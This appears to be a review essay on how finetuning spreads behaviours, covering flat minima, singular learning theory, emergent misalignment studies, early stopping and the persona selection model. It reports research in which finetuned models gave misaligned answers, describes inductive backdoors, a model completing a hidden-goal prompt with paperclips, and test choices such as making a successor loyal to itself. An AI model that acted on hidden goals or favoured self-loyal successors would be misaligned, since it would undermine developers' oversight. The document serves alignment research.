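With continuous weights, a solution's volume depends on how flat its minimum is. Training ends near a minimum, where small changes no longer lower the loss, and a minimum is flat if the weights can move some distance without raising the loss much. Flat minima have short descriptions because their weights need less precision. They also have far more volume, since in a model with N weights, a minimum twice as wide in every direction has 2ᴺ times the volume. University of Oxford's *New Study Explains Why Neural Networks Prefer “Flatter” Solutions* reports that instabilities during training push gradient descent towards flatter regions, which may be a more direct reason that training finds them. If the narrow goblin solution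 depends on extra weights that recognise the prompt, it should be the sharper of the two.

Flatness is known to be a flawed measure. In many networks, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves every output unchanged but makes the minimum look much sharper in some directions. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* concedes this and accepts that flatness is not the only thing that matters. It still defends the link to generalisation, arguing that flatter solutions are more compressible and tend to leave wider margins between classes.

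Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, tested the link by training networks on different fractions of MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. Networks trained on all the digits also fitted a small subset of them. Measured by the loss on that subset alone, these networks sat in sharper minima with much smaller volumes than networks trained only on the subset, but they were far more accurate on new digits. Training on the subset therefore found flatter solutions, even though sharper ones that also fitted it generalised better.

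This result weakens the claim that flat solutions generalise best, but it supports the volume account of the goblin question, which is also about what training finds. A developer who trains only on Nerdy examples and wants goblins confined to the Nerdy prompt is somewhat like someone who trains on 1% of the digits and hopes to get the network that the full dataset would produce. The solution exists, but it may occupy too little of the weight space for training to reach it. Fan and colleagues found exceptions on two smaller problems, one of them modular arithmetic, where training reached minima smaller than those from larger datasets. They suggest that many small minima of the same kind could still have a large combined volume.

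### Singular learning theory and free energy

Singular learning theory, developed by Sumio Watanabe, treats volume more rigorously. It covers models, including neural networks, in which many weight settings compute the same function. Its central quantity is the learning coefficient λ, which describes how quickly the volume of acceptable weights shrinks as the permitted excess loss falls. Halving that loss divides the volume by about 2 to the power λ. When all d weights of a model matter independently, λ = d/2. It is lower when some weights can compensate for others or cease to matter. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the example of two weights, a and b, with loss a²b². The loss is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the solutions form a cross instead of a single point, and λ is 1/2 instead of 1.

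The theory concerns a Bayesian learner, which begins with a probability distribution over weight settings and updates it on the data. The probability of ending up in some region of weight space is proportional to e⁻ᶠ, where F is the region's free energy. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, give the expansion, which without its smaller terms is

F ≈ nL + λ log n

L is the average loss per example at the best point in the region, so nL is lower for regions that fit the data better, and λ log n is higher for more complex regions. The region with the lower free energy has the higher posterior probability.

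As an invented example, suppose λ is 10 for the broad goblin solution and 14 for the narrow one, and the narrow solution's loss is lower by 0.01 per example. The broad solution then has an advantage of 4 log n from simplicity, against the narrow solution's 0.01n from fit.

| Training examples | Broad solution's advantage from simplicity | Narrow solution's advantage from fit | Favoured solution |
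|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18.4 | 1 | Broad |
| 1,000 | 27.6 | 10 | Broad |
| 3,200 | 32.3 | 32 | About even |
| 10,000 | 36.8 | 100 | Narrow |

The narrow solution wins only beyond about 3,200 examples. At 1,000, the odds still favour the broad one by about 45 million to one.

Only examples from other contexts can create the loss gap. If 1% of the data has no system prompt and no goblins, and the broad solution's loss is one unit higher on each of those examples, the average gap is 0.01 and the broad solution stops being favoured after about 32 counterexamples. A broad solution that gave goblins a 99% probability everywhere would have 4.6 units of loss on each, so seven counterexamples in a set of 1,000 would be enough. If the data include no other contexts, the gap is zero and the odds in favour of the broad solution are n⁴ to one, or a trillion to one at 1,000 examples. The fairly bold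 prediction is that more Nerdy data would then make the broad solution more likely.

The argument depends entirely on λ being lower for the broad solution. When all the data are Nerdy, weight changes that affect only other prompts don't change the training loss for either solution. λ therefore measures only how tightly the weights must be set to produce goblins under the Nerdy prompt. The broad solution has a lower λ if it can do this with fewer constraints than a solution that also conditions on the prompt. This is plausible but needs measuring, as do the results of training broad and narrow solutions side by side. λ also changes with the data, so holding it at 10 and 14 while adding counterexamples is a simplification.

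A larger doubt is whether gradient descent behaves like a Bayesian learner at all. Wang and Murfet call this a hypothesis rather than a theorem, and *Math for AI safety* calls it a central open question. Wang and Murfet have some evidence for it from small transformers (the type of network behind language models) that learned to classify strings of brackets. Two rules fitted the training data perfectly: checking that the brackets nest properly, and checking only that there are equally many of each kind. For example, the string ")(" has equally many of each but doesn't nest properly. Wang and Murfet calculated which training examples would raise λ for one rule more than for the other, then changed how often those examples appeared. This shifted the proportion of trained models that used each rule, as the theory predicts. The bracket rules are a good analogue of the goblin rules, though these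 transformers were trained from scratch and so had no earlier learned behaviour to build on.

### Measuring simplicity from the pretrained model

Finetuning starts from the habits a language model already has. Measured from random weights, both goblin rules are very complex, because both require a command of English. But the complexity that matters in finetuning is how much each rule adds to what the pretrained model can already do, and that can be very little. Urdshals and colleagues cite a 2021 result on RoBERTa, a language model with 335 million weights, in which adjusting 200 numbers reached 90% of the performance of full finetuning on a task. At 16 bits each, those numbers take up 400 bytes, compared with 670 megabytes for the whole model.

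Starting from the pretrained model can also change which rule is simpler. A chat model already reads its system prompt and behaves differently under a playful one, so making a new behaviour depend on the prompt may add almost no complexity. The rule "always mention a goblin" is equally short whatever the training prompt, so a fixed measure of simplicity can't explain why Zhao and colleagues found much more spread from the helpful-assistant prompt than from others. A measure that starts from the pretrained model might explain it, for example if adjusting an existing persona takes a smaller change than building a new rule.

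*A Bayesian Model Selection Criterion for Selecting Pretraining Checkpoints* (2024) applies free energy to finetuning. Its "downstream free energy" is low when many weight settings close to a pretrained model do well on the finetuning task, and the paper predicts that such a model will adapt more successfully. The same method could be used to compare broad and narrow solutions by counting the nearby weight settings that produce each.

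How pretraining sets these costs is known exactly only for very simple networks. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, study one in which each input feature has a single coefficient, formed by multiplying weights from two layers. Of all the coefficients that fit the finetuning data, training picks the set with the lowest total penalty, and the penalty on a feature depends on how strong pretraining made it. In one limiting case the total is

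sum over features of (finetuned coefficient)² / |pretrained coefficient|

A goblin score might depend on two features, one present in every conversation and the other present only under the Nerdy prompt. Both are present in all the training examples, and finetuning has to add 4 logits between them. If their pretrained strengths are 1 and 0.25, the simplest solution puts 3.2 logits on the general feature and 0.8 on the Nerdy one. The goblin score then rises by 3.2 logits even without the Nerdy prompt, so the habit spreads. If pretraining had reversed the two strengths, the same finetuning data would raise the score by only 0.8 logits without the prompt.

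Pretraining matters less in other regimes, which depend on the size of the weights before pretraining. If the weights were large throughout the network, finetuning spreads the change over many features, regardless of how strong those features were after pretraining. If they were much smaller in the first layer than in the second, finetuning uses as few features as possible, again regardless of their pretrained strength. In an intermediate regime, finetuning reuses strong features and keeps their number fairly low. Anguita and colleagues prove that no choice of initial weights gives the full benefit of both reusing strong features and using few features.

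They also tested the theory on an image network, which they pretrained on 98 classes of photographs and finetuned on two more, repeating this for fifty random splits. Smaller initial weights in the earlier layers improved accuracy on the two new classes, and larger weights throughout the network reduced it, broadly as predicted. This is decent evidence that pretraining shapes the bias of finetuning in real networks. The tests covered only the classes used in finetuning, so they don't measure how finetuned behaviour spreads to other contexts.

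### Fragile measures

If simplicity explains generalisation, measures of simplicity should track a network's performance. Zhang and Louis (2025) argue in *Position* that many don't. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on pictures of clothing and computed its path norm, which adds up the products of weights along every route through the network. With stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and momentum, the path norm started at around 100,000 and fell steadily as they added training data. With Adam, another common optimiser, it was near 0.1 and showed no steady trend. When they cut Adam's learning rate by a factor of ten, the path norm rose back above 100,000. The network's test error barely changed throughout.

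PAC-Bayes measures based on the weights were steadier, but one of the most respected gave nearly the same values for handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10, although the network made far more errors on CIFAR-10. Zhang and Louis also examined the compression approach behind the 16.6% bound. Most of that bound came from the compressed network's many errors on its own training data. The complexity term, which is supposed to explain generalisation, stayed almost flat as the dataset grew.

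Defenders of these measures can reply that a measure should respond to the optimiser, since optimisers influence which solution training finds. Zhang and Louis agree when the network's predictions change, but object to measures that change greatly while the predictions stay essentially the same. Defenders can also reply that newer versions of these measures correct for the scale of the weights. Zhang and Louis say they tested such versions and still found reversals.

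One PAC-Bayes bound did pass their tests. It uses the probability that random weights fit the training set. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) uses the same probability to express the idea that a well-matched prior leads to low error. The bound ranked the three datasets correctly and tracked the fall in error as the training set grew. This supports the volume account, because the probability is the share of weight space that fits the training set. However, Zhang and Louis calculated it with an approximation based on extremely wide networks, which leaves out the optimiser and the learning of new features. They accept this limitation and treat the bound as a benchmark for other measures. The omission matters for finetuning because the starting weights and the path from them may decide how far a behaviour spreads.

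### Would random solutions generalise as well?

A method called guess and check tests the volume hypothesis more directly. It draws random weights until a network fits the training data, then compares that network with one trained by gradient descent. If volume explains generalisation, the two should do about equally well on new examples.

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) analysed this mathematically for matrix factorisation, in which a network reconstructs a table of numbers from too few measurements. In the paper's experiments, the table had 25 entries with a simple underlying pattern, and the network had to fit 15 measurements. The paper proved that as the network gets wider, guess and check becomes no better than drawing one random setting and ignoring the data. The entries produced by a very wide random network behave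 like independent random numbers, so fitting the measurements gives no information about the rest of the table. Gradient descent did well at every width in the cases the theorem covers, so the volume hypothesis provably fails in those cases.

Depth has the opposite effect. Multiplying many random matrices tends to produce a matrix with one dominant pattern, which is the kind the network had to find. The probability that a fitting random solution generalises badly therefore falls in proportion to 1/depth, so guess and check approaches perfect performance as depth grows. Both theorems rest on strong assumptions. The width result requires a symmetric activation function, which excludes the most popular one, and the depth result covers only linear networks and the simplest possible pattern.

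Pakman and colleagues ran the comparison on image networks small enough to measure, with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights that could each be only +1 or −1. Guessing would have taken far too long, so they used a sampling method from physics to estimate how many weight settings reach each combination of training and test accuracy. The results for their basic network on handwritten digits were:

| Training examples | Typical random solution, test accuracy | Gradient descent, test accuracy | Gap in points |
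|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

The gap also shrank with more data in most of Pakman and colleagues' other comparisons. They use this to reconcile earlier studies, since the one in which random solutions did badly used at most 32 examples, while the more favourable *High entropy advantage in neural networks generalizability* (2026) used many more. *High entropy advantage* found that solutions from the largest regions of weight space generally outperformed those found by SGD. The advantage was greater in narrower networks, which fits the width theorem.

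So defenders of the volume account can fairly say that it works better as the data narrow down the possible solutions. This defence is weaker for finetuning under a single prompt, because extra Nerdy examples don't narrow down what the model does under other prompts. Finetuning may there resemble the top row of the table, where volume alone was a poor guide and the biases of gradient descent mattered most.

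## Tests of whether a broad change is easier to learn than a narrow one

One way to study gradient descent's biases in finetuning is to build a solution it normally misses and compare that with the one it finds. Soligo, Turner and colleagues did this for bad medical advice in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2025, published as a paper in 2026). The model could learn either "give bad advice" or "give bad advice when the question is medical". As in the goblin problem, the narrow rule adds a condition, but here the condition is a topic rather than a system prompt.

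### Confining bad advice to medicine

*Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, an interim post by the same team, reports that after ordinary finetuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, the model gave bad advice in about 60% of its answers to medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. The team then tried to confine the behaviour to medicine by adding good advice in other fields, but the model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad. The rate of misaligned answers to general questions fell to zero only when they diluted the bad advice 1:12, and at that ratio the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

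This result fits poorly with the free-energy argument, in which a small share of counterexamples can be enough to favour a narrow solution, because five-sixths of the data here contradicted the broad rule. Either the narrow rule is much more complex than it looks, or finetuning is a poor approximation to a Bayesian learner.

Penalising changes outside medicine directly did work. The team trained on

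total loss = loss on bad medical advice + β × divergence from the original model on other topics

where the divergence measures how far the finetuned model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original's. To compute it, they had GPT-4o rewrite each medical example as a parallel one in another field, such as finance. With a large β, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. So a narrow solution exists, and it gives about as much bad medical advice as the broad one. With a smaller β, some models only looked narrow. When the team scaled up the finetuned weights, broad misalignment appeared, which means that these models had learned the broad change at a strength too low to show.

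Repeated training on a tiny dataset (about four examples for a rank-1 adapter and 15 to 25 for a rank-32 adapter) also produced narrow models. These models gave bad medical advice much less often, and in some cases all their misaligned answers were in Mandarin, so they are not an ideal comparison. Still, the result fits the free-energy prediction that more data from a single context makes the broad rule more likely.

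### How the two solutions compare

The team trained narrow and broad solutions in three forms: a single vector added to the model's activations, a rank-1 adapter and a rank-32 adapter. To compare efficiency, they multiplied each learned change by a range of factors and measured the loss on the medical data at each size. To compare stability, they mixed each change x with orthogonal noise y, giving √(1 − ε²) x + εy, and measured how quickly the loss rose with ε. The comparison with pretraining text comes from the talk by Soligo and colleagues.

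| Comparison | Broad solution | Narrow solution |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on bad medical advice, at the best size | Lower | Higher |
| Best size of the learned change | Usually smaller | Usually larger |
| Rise in loss as noise increases | Slower | Faster |
| Effect on predictions for pretraining text, at equal size | Larger | Smaller |

When the team removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow solutions turned into broad ones.

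Some of these results would be expected even if the broad change were no easier to learn. The broad solution came from minimising the medical loss alone, whereas the narrow one had to satisfy the penalty as well. If training works properly, dropping the penalty can't leave the model with a higher medical loss. A narrow solution is also generally no longer at a minimum once the penalty is gone, so further training will move it. The stronger evidence is that it moved to the broad solution instead of to a better narrow one, and that the narrow solution had a higher medical loss despite needing a larger change. The noise test is a little harder to interpret because, if the noise scales with the learned change, as the formula suggests, the larger narrow changes received more noise in absolute terms.

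A rule with no condition fits the medical data better, even though every example is medical. In the discussion below the post, one of its authors suggests that this is because the narrow model's check for medical questions is imperfect and log loss penalises occasional misses heavily. Suppose, with invented figures, that a broad model gives the bad answer a probability of 90% on every medical question. A narrow model gives it 95% on 97% of them, but mistakes the other 3% for non-medical questions and gives it only 0.1% there. The narrow model's average probability is higher, at 92%, but its average loss is also higher, at 0.26 compared with 0.11 for the broad model.

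A reader objected that language models are very good at recognising medical questions, and could treat doubtful cases as medical without also praising Hitler. This is a good objection, and the reader's alternative explanation is more plausible. Training reaches a good version of a simple rule sooner because the rule has fewer parts to get right.

The effect on pretraining text suggests another reason. If a small weight change in some direction greatly alters the model's predictions, training can use that direction to reduce the loss without moving the weights far. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports similar evidence from Qwen2.5-14B, where the weight directions shared by three misaligned models had about seven times the total curvature of random ones, and none was flat. The broad change is therefore easy to learn because the original model is sensitive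 to it.

### Which comes first during training

If broad misalignment were always the easiest way to learn a bad behaviour, the two should appear at the same time. Schreiber and Goldstein checked this by testing models partway through training. They trained rank-32 adapters on twelve open models from four families, with 4 billion to 671 billion weights. Each run made one pass through 5,400 coding examples in about 40 steps, with about eight checkpoints saved. They counted a checkpoint as safe if its alignment score was not significantly worse than that of the same model trained on secure code. The table covers the seven runs that ended in misalignment.

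| Model and run | Last safe step | Insecure coding learned by then |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first run | 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second run | 8 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 36 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-235B, first run | 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, second run | 12 | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 32 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28 | 87.2% |

Stopping at the last safe checkpoint kept 93% of the coding behaviour on average, and at least 90% in five of the seven runs. OpenAI doesn't provide checkpoints for GPT-4o, so Schreiber and Goldstein cut its learning rate to 3% of the default instead. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

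Misalignment appeared late in learning the task, but this was not always late in training, since DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned nearly all of the coding behaviour after a fifth of the steps. A model classed as "safe" could also be slightly misaligned, because 720 answers per model may be too few to detect it. Even so, a model that writes insecure code but scores normally on alignment has learned something close to a narrow solution without a penalty pushing it towards one.

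When models were trained on medical advice, by contrast, misalignment appeared after the training loss had completed 38.6% of its fall on average, and in every model it appeared before 90%. Soligo and Turner's experiments also used medical advice, so the two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Chance also affects the timing. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base on insecure code, truthfulness started to decline when the model had learned only 5.9% of the task, while in the other run the model learned the whole task before any decline.

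Early stopping may sometimes hide misalignment instead of preventing it. Schreiber and Goldstein gave the stopped models hostile system prompts, such as an instruction to be evil. Under that prompt, the stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, closer to its secure-code version (36%) than to its fully trained version (74%). The stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43% to 48% of the time under three such prompts, closer to its fully trained version (52% to 53%) than to its secure-code version (21% to 27%), so it had apparently already learned much of the broad change.

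### Searching for better solutions at the same loss

A narrow solution would be more useful to developers if they could reach it without a penalty or a loss of performance. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for one by finetuning Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with learning rate schedules that lowered the rate smoothly, restarted it or cycled it up and down. They then searched for pairs of runs in which one run had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other, and recorded the largest difference in score.

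| Test questions | Number of questions | Largest difference in alignment, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| General user questions | 24 | 9.9 |
| General user questions | 200 | 4.1 |
| Questions about harm | 24 | 14.4 |
| Questions about harm | 320 | 1.5 |

With few questions, some runs looked much better than others, but most of the difference disappeared in a larger test. Noise inflates the measure because it uses the most favourable pair, so the small final values are more convincing. Training loss still predicted misalignment well, with a correlation of 0.84 between loss and alignment on the 320 questions about harm. That steady relationship is hard to reconcile with a long safe phase early in training.

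The null result comes from a fairly small search. Every run used the same data and started from the same model, and the loss curves for different schedules ended up close together. Zhang and colleagues accept that the runs may all have reached the same minimum, or different minima that are equally misaligned. Their criterion would also have excluded the narrow medical solution, which fitted its training data worse than the broad one.

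Comparing models at equal training loss rules out the possibility that a behaviour spread further in one model only because that model learned the training data better. Other factors can also affect spread. In an artificial language task in *Facts in Stats* (2025), models reached 100% accuracy in the contexts they trained on but could still fail in others. Training on more varied contexts led them to solutions that worked in both the training contexts and new ones.

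Two models can have the same loss without having learned the same thing, because the loss is an average. For example, one may have learned the tone of the bad advice and the other its content. A search that finds only broad solutions also does not prove that no narrow solution exists at that loss. A useful comparison for the medical experiments would be to shrink the broad change until its loss matched that of the narrow one, then check whether the model still gave misaligned answers to general questions.

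### Predicting which questions bring out misalignment

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a model's activations before finetuning predict where misalignment will appear. They recorded the activations on each test question, projected them onto 150 random directions, and fitted a linear model to the harmlessness scores after finetuning. On questions left out of the fit, the predictions explained 22% to 52% of the variation in scores. Activations from the pretrained model, before any chat training, explained a similar share, 27% to 48%. When the researchers shuffled the scores, the linear model had no predictive power.

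Fitting the linear model requires scores from a model that is already misaligned, so this is not quite a forecast. Some of the predictable variation may also come from the questions. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, had a language model rate how much room each prompt left for a coherent but harmful answer, and prompts with higher ratings produced more misalignment. For example, a request to summarise a passage of mathematics leaves very little room for such an answer, no matter how broad a rule the finetuned model has learned.

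### Simplicity or the organisation of the pretrained model

All these experiments on language models started from models already trained on an enormous amount of human text. They can show that a broad change is easy for such a model to learn, but not that broad rules are simpler for neural networks in general. Soligo and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no pretraining experiments and did not test whether their measures predict how a model will generalise.

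Askin and colleagues varied the pretraining, using a small model and an artificial language. Each prompt contained a sequence of hidden steps, and each task specified which steps to repeat in the answer. Every task had two valid versions, such as repeating the last step or the first step, and they arbitrarily labelled the second version misaligned. They trained the model to use the first version everywhere, then finetuned it on the second version for one task in one subject area.

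For the easiest task, the second version spread to 15% to 18% of answers in other areas, whatever its share of the pretraining data. For the hardest task, raising that share from 32.5% to 100% increased the spread from about 7% to 15%. The rules were equally simple in every condition, so simplicity alone cannot explain the increase. Pretraining must have changed how the model handled the hard task.

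Evidence from ordinary language models is less consistent. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) applied the same insecure-code finetuning to checkpoints from different points in pretraining. Some became more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the direction changed repeatedly across checkpoints, though small effects can change sign by chance. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models whose pretraining data treated text about AI differently. All four became misaligned after finetuning on each of three harmful datasets, and no pretraining condition was consistently better. How easily a model learns the broad change therefore does not seem to depend much on the text about AI in its pretraining data.

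Finetuning may select among behaviours that the model already has. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) constructed artificial cases in which training changed which policy a model expressed without changing the policies themselves. If finetuning works this way, a broad change would be easy to learn when it only required switching to an existing policy. A narrow change, such as giving terrible medical advice but good advice on everything else, would be hard to learn if no existing policy behaved that way.

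This would also help to explain why narrow solutions are sometimes easy to find, as when Zhao and colleagues trained goblin habits under prompts other than the helpful-assistant one. Chat models may already have a way to confine a habit to one persona, but not a way to confine bad advice to medicine.

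## Finetuning as evidence about a character: the persona selection model

If finetuning often switches a model to a pattern it already has, characters are an obvious candidate for those patterns. To continue a story in which a woman asks a colleague to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, a language model needs some representation of what he wants and what he would do about it. Building on this observation, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people and AI systems. Post-training, the finetuning that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant, then refines one of these characters, the model's default persona, which they call the Assistant.

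Marks and colleagues predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would give that answer to that request. They expect training to make the Assistant more like that character. Someone who slips a security hole into a stranger's code is probably not a competent, honest assistant, and may be malicious or sarcastic. But someone who writes the same code for a teacher who asked for it is just being helpful. The account therefore explains why the insecure and educational datasets gave different results.

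Marks and colleagues do not claim the idea as their own, and trace it to Jacob Andreas, the pseudonymous writer janus and others from 2022 onwards. One forerunner, *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023), treated language models as predictors of the world that people might use safely by choosing carefully what to condition them on.

*A Case for Model Persona Research*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, uses a looser version of the idea that doesn't require human-like characters. It defines personas as collections of propensities that go together, so that training on some of them brings out the rest. It cites a toy experiment in which Fabien Roger first trained an artificial "persona" into a model, defined by the passwords it wrote. When Roger then finetuned the model to output some of those passwords, it started to output the others too.

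### The stricter claim that finetuning is conditioning

Marks and colleagues distinguish their account from a stricter one, in which finetuning amounts to Bayesian conditioning. On this view, the model has a probability for each kind of author who might have written a text, and each training example raises the probability of the authors most likely to have written it. For two kinds of author, malicious and ordinary,

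odds of malicious after n examples = prior odds × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

where each r is a likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more probable the answer is from the malicious author than from the ordinary one. The table starts from a 1% probability of malice, which is odds of 1 to 99.

| Examples seen | Probability of malice, r = 10 | r = 1.1 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 9.2% | 1.1% | 1% |
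| 2 | 50.3% | 1.2% | 1% |
| 3 | 91.0% | 1.3% | 1% |

If the prompt requests the behaviour, both authors would comply about equally often, so the ratio is close to 1 and the probability barely changes. Inoculation prompting relies on this.

For text in a prompt, there is an idealised case where this arithmetic is exact. Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, consider a transformer trained perfectly on artificial sequences, each produced by a hidden process k that the experimenter draws at random. Its predictions are then

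p(next token | text) = sum over k of p(next token | k, text) × p(k | text)

where p(k | text) is proportional to the prior probability of k times the probability that k would produce the text. The weights stay fixed throughout, so the result doesn't cover finetuning.

Finetuning departs from Bayesian updating in several ways. Multiplying the ratios assumes that the examples are independent once the author is known, but a finetuning set usually comes from a single source and contains many similar examples. One of the authors of *the persona selection model* estimated in the LessWrong discussion of the post that about a sixth of the insecure-code examples contain the same flaw, a command that gives every user full access to a file. Near-copies of one mistake should not count as separate observations. Training may also go through the same examples several times, whereas a Bayesian learns nothing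 new from rereading them. Schreiber and Goldstein's GPT-4o runs also showed that changing the learning rate changes the result even when the evidence stays the same.

Gradient steps also shrink as the model assigns the answer a higher probability, whereas in the formula above, every example with a ratio of 10 multiplies the odds by 10, whether it is the first or the hundredth.

The strict version can be far off, as in the original experiment. With a likelihood ratio of only 1.1 per example, about 73 examples would raise the probability of malice from 1% to 91%. If a malicious author always gave misaligned answers, the observed 20% after 6,000 examples would imply an average ratio of about 1.0005, so each example would provide almost no evidence of malice. A defender could reply that a malicious author answers most questions normally, but the strict version would then need a separate theory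 of how often such an author gives misaligned answers. Marks and colleagues consider the strict view somewhat too strong, and their own account only requires training to move the Assistant in the right direction.

### Old bird names and dry economics

Insecure code is an awkward test of the persona selection model because writing it is bad behaviour, so the finetuning might just weaken the model's safety training. Marks and colleagues point to a cleaner case from late 2025. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley and colleagues trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it then answered unrelated questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century. For example, it gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct from 1876 to 1889.

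The names are harmless, and they are linked to the number of states by the period in which someone might have written both. A period is not a personality trait, so "character" has to cover anything a text reveals about its author. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* similarly interprets finetuning as revising the model's estimate of what kind of author produced the data.

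In a more practical example, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, finetuned GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with answers in dry academic prose. The answers leaned right, leaned left or were balanced, and all were defensible enough to pass a moderation filter. The right-leaning set moved the model's answers to the right on topics such as criminal justice and the environment, and the left-leaning set moved them to the left by a similar amount. Answers about holidays and food also shifted, but answers to neutral questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, hardly changed.

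Graham and colleagues also asked eight open questions of the form "What do you think about immigrants?", collected 20 answers to each, and used GPT-4.1 to judge which answers were extreme.

| Finetuning data | Extreme answers |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Balanced economics, academic tone | 0% |
| Left-leaning economics, academic tone | 1% |
| Right-leaning economics, academic tone | 28% |
| Right-leaning economics, ordinary assistant tone | 2% |
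| Right-leaning business and finance advice | 8% |
| Conservative taste in music | 51% |

The two versions of right-leaning economics have the same questions and content. Rewriting the training answers in ChatGPT's usual tone nearly eliminated the model's extreme answers, which makes sense if the familiar tone is evidence that the speaker is still the usual Assistant. Tone also mattered in an experiment by Graham and colleagues, who finetuned a model on accurate food-safety advice in the style of a wellness magazine, then presented it with users who had dangerous delusions about their health. On a scale where 1 means fully correcting the user, its score fell from 0.74 to 0.58.

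The shifts also resemble the views of particular types of people more than positions on a left-right scale. A model trained to be snobbish about classical music gave right-leaning answers about transgender people but left-leaning ones about the environment, as a certain kind of professor might. In a poster on the work, Graham and colleagues say they don't really know the mechanism, but the models seem to adopt specific personas.

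A finetuned character doesn't explain some of the results well. The right-trained models also preferred turning right at a fork, stirring clockwise and the starboard side of a ship, while the left-trained models preferred left and anticlockwise. Nothing about being a conservative economist predicts these preferences, and an association between words explains them better. On 85 prompts that pushed for extreme left-wing views, the right-leaning economics model scored 0.31 for extremity, up from 0.11 before finetuning. It scored slightly lower, 0.28, on the matching right-wing prompts, as did the model trained on balanced economics. Much of the rise on these leading prompts therefore seems to come from something other than a right-wing character, perhaps a general willingness to argue whatever case the user asks for.

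The effect depends on the model and the other training data. In Gemma-3 12B, a smaller open model from Google, the average rightward shift was about a fifth as large as in GPT-4.1 and the leftward shift about half as large. When Graham and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of ordinary assistant data, about half of the leftward shift in GPT-4.1 remained, but the rightward shift was significant on only two of ten topics.

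### Showing the examples in a prompt instead

If finetuning and prompting both work by conditioning, the same examples should have similar effects either way. Graham and colleagues tested this by putting five of the training questions and answers into the system prompt of the original GPT-4.1. They averaged the results over five random selections of examples. On new economics questions, the prompted model shifted most of the way towards the finetuned one. On other topics, it generally shifted in the same direction but by much less, and the right-leaning examples had little effect on most topics.

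The prompt's smaller effect isn't by itself evidence against conditioning, since the prompt contained only five examples and the finetuning made four passes over 200. If the prior probability of a right-wing author is 1%, and each example is 1.5 times as likely if the author is right-wing, five examples raise that probability only to about 7%, while 200 make it practically certain.

The difference between topics is harder to explain. If one inferred character produced all the answers, a prompt that moved the economics answers most of the way should have moved the others too. The most likely reason it didn't is that the prompt presented the examples as the way the model should respond. An ordinary assistant would follow that instruction on economics questions without holding the views itself, so the examples, like those in the educational dataset, are weak evidence about the Assistant's character.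 This explanation reconciles the result with the persona selection model, but it also means the comparison wasn't a fair test of whether prompting and finetuning update the same thing.

Two further comparisons fit this reading only partly. Prompts with five examples from the insecure-code data didn't reproduce broad misalignment. But for a model finetuned to claim it is conscious, the prompted version showed the associated preferences nearly as often as the finetuned one (27.4% compared with 31.5%). A prompt that simply assigned the persona raised the rate to 82.3%. Graham and colleagues recommend such prompts as an easy way to preview the direction in which finetuning will shift a model. The prompts are less useful for ruling out a shift, because finetuning sometimes caused a large one on a topic where the prompt caused none.

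### Changing the characters the model knows

The account also predicts that changing the characters in pretraining data will change the Assistant. AI characters should have an especially strong effect, because post-training teaches the model that the Assistant is an AI. When Marks and colleagues began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with an unfinished sentence about hiding its secret goal, the model finished it with making paperclips, the stock goal of AI villains. Nothing in its post-training plausibly rewarded that goal.

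*Alignment Pretraining* tested the prediction by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The models then answered questions by choosing between a good and a bad action for an AI assistant, such as making its successor loyal to its developers or to itself. For some of the questions, the team had generated thousands of documents about AIs in similar situations. These documents made up about 1% of the pretraining data for two of the models. The team held back another set of questions to test whether the effect generalised.

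| AI-related pretraining text | Bad choices, questions with matching documents | Bad choices, held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect that carried over to new questions, while the bad examples had a small effect that did not. The benefit of the good examples persisted after identical post-training. When prompted to be a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the model with good examples made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

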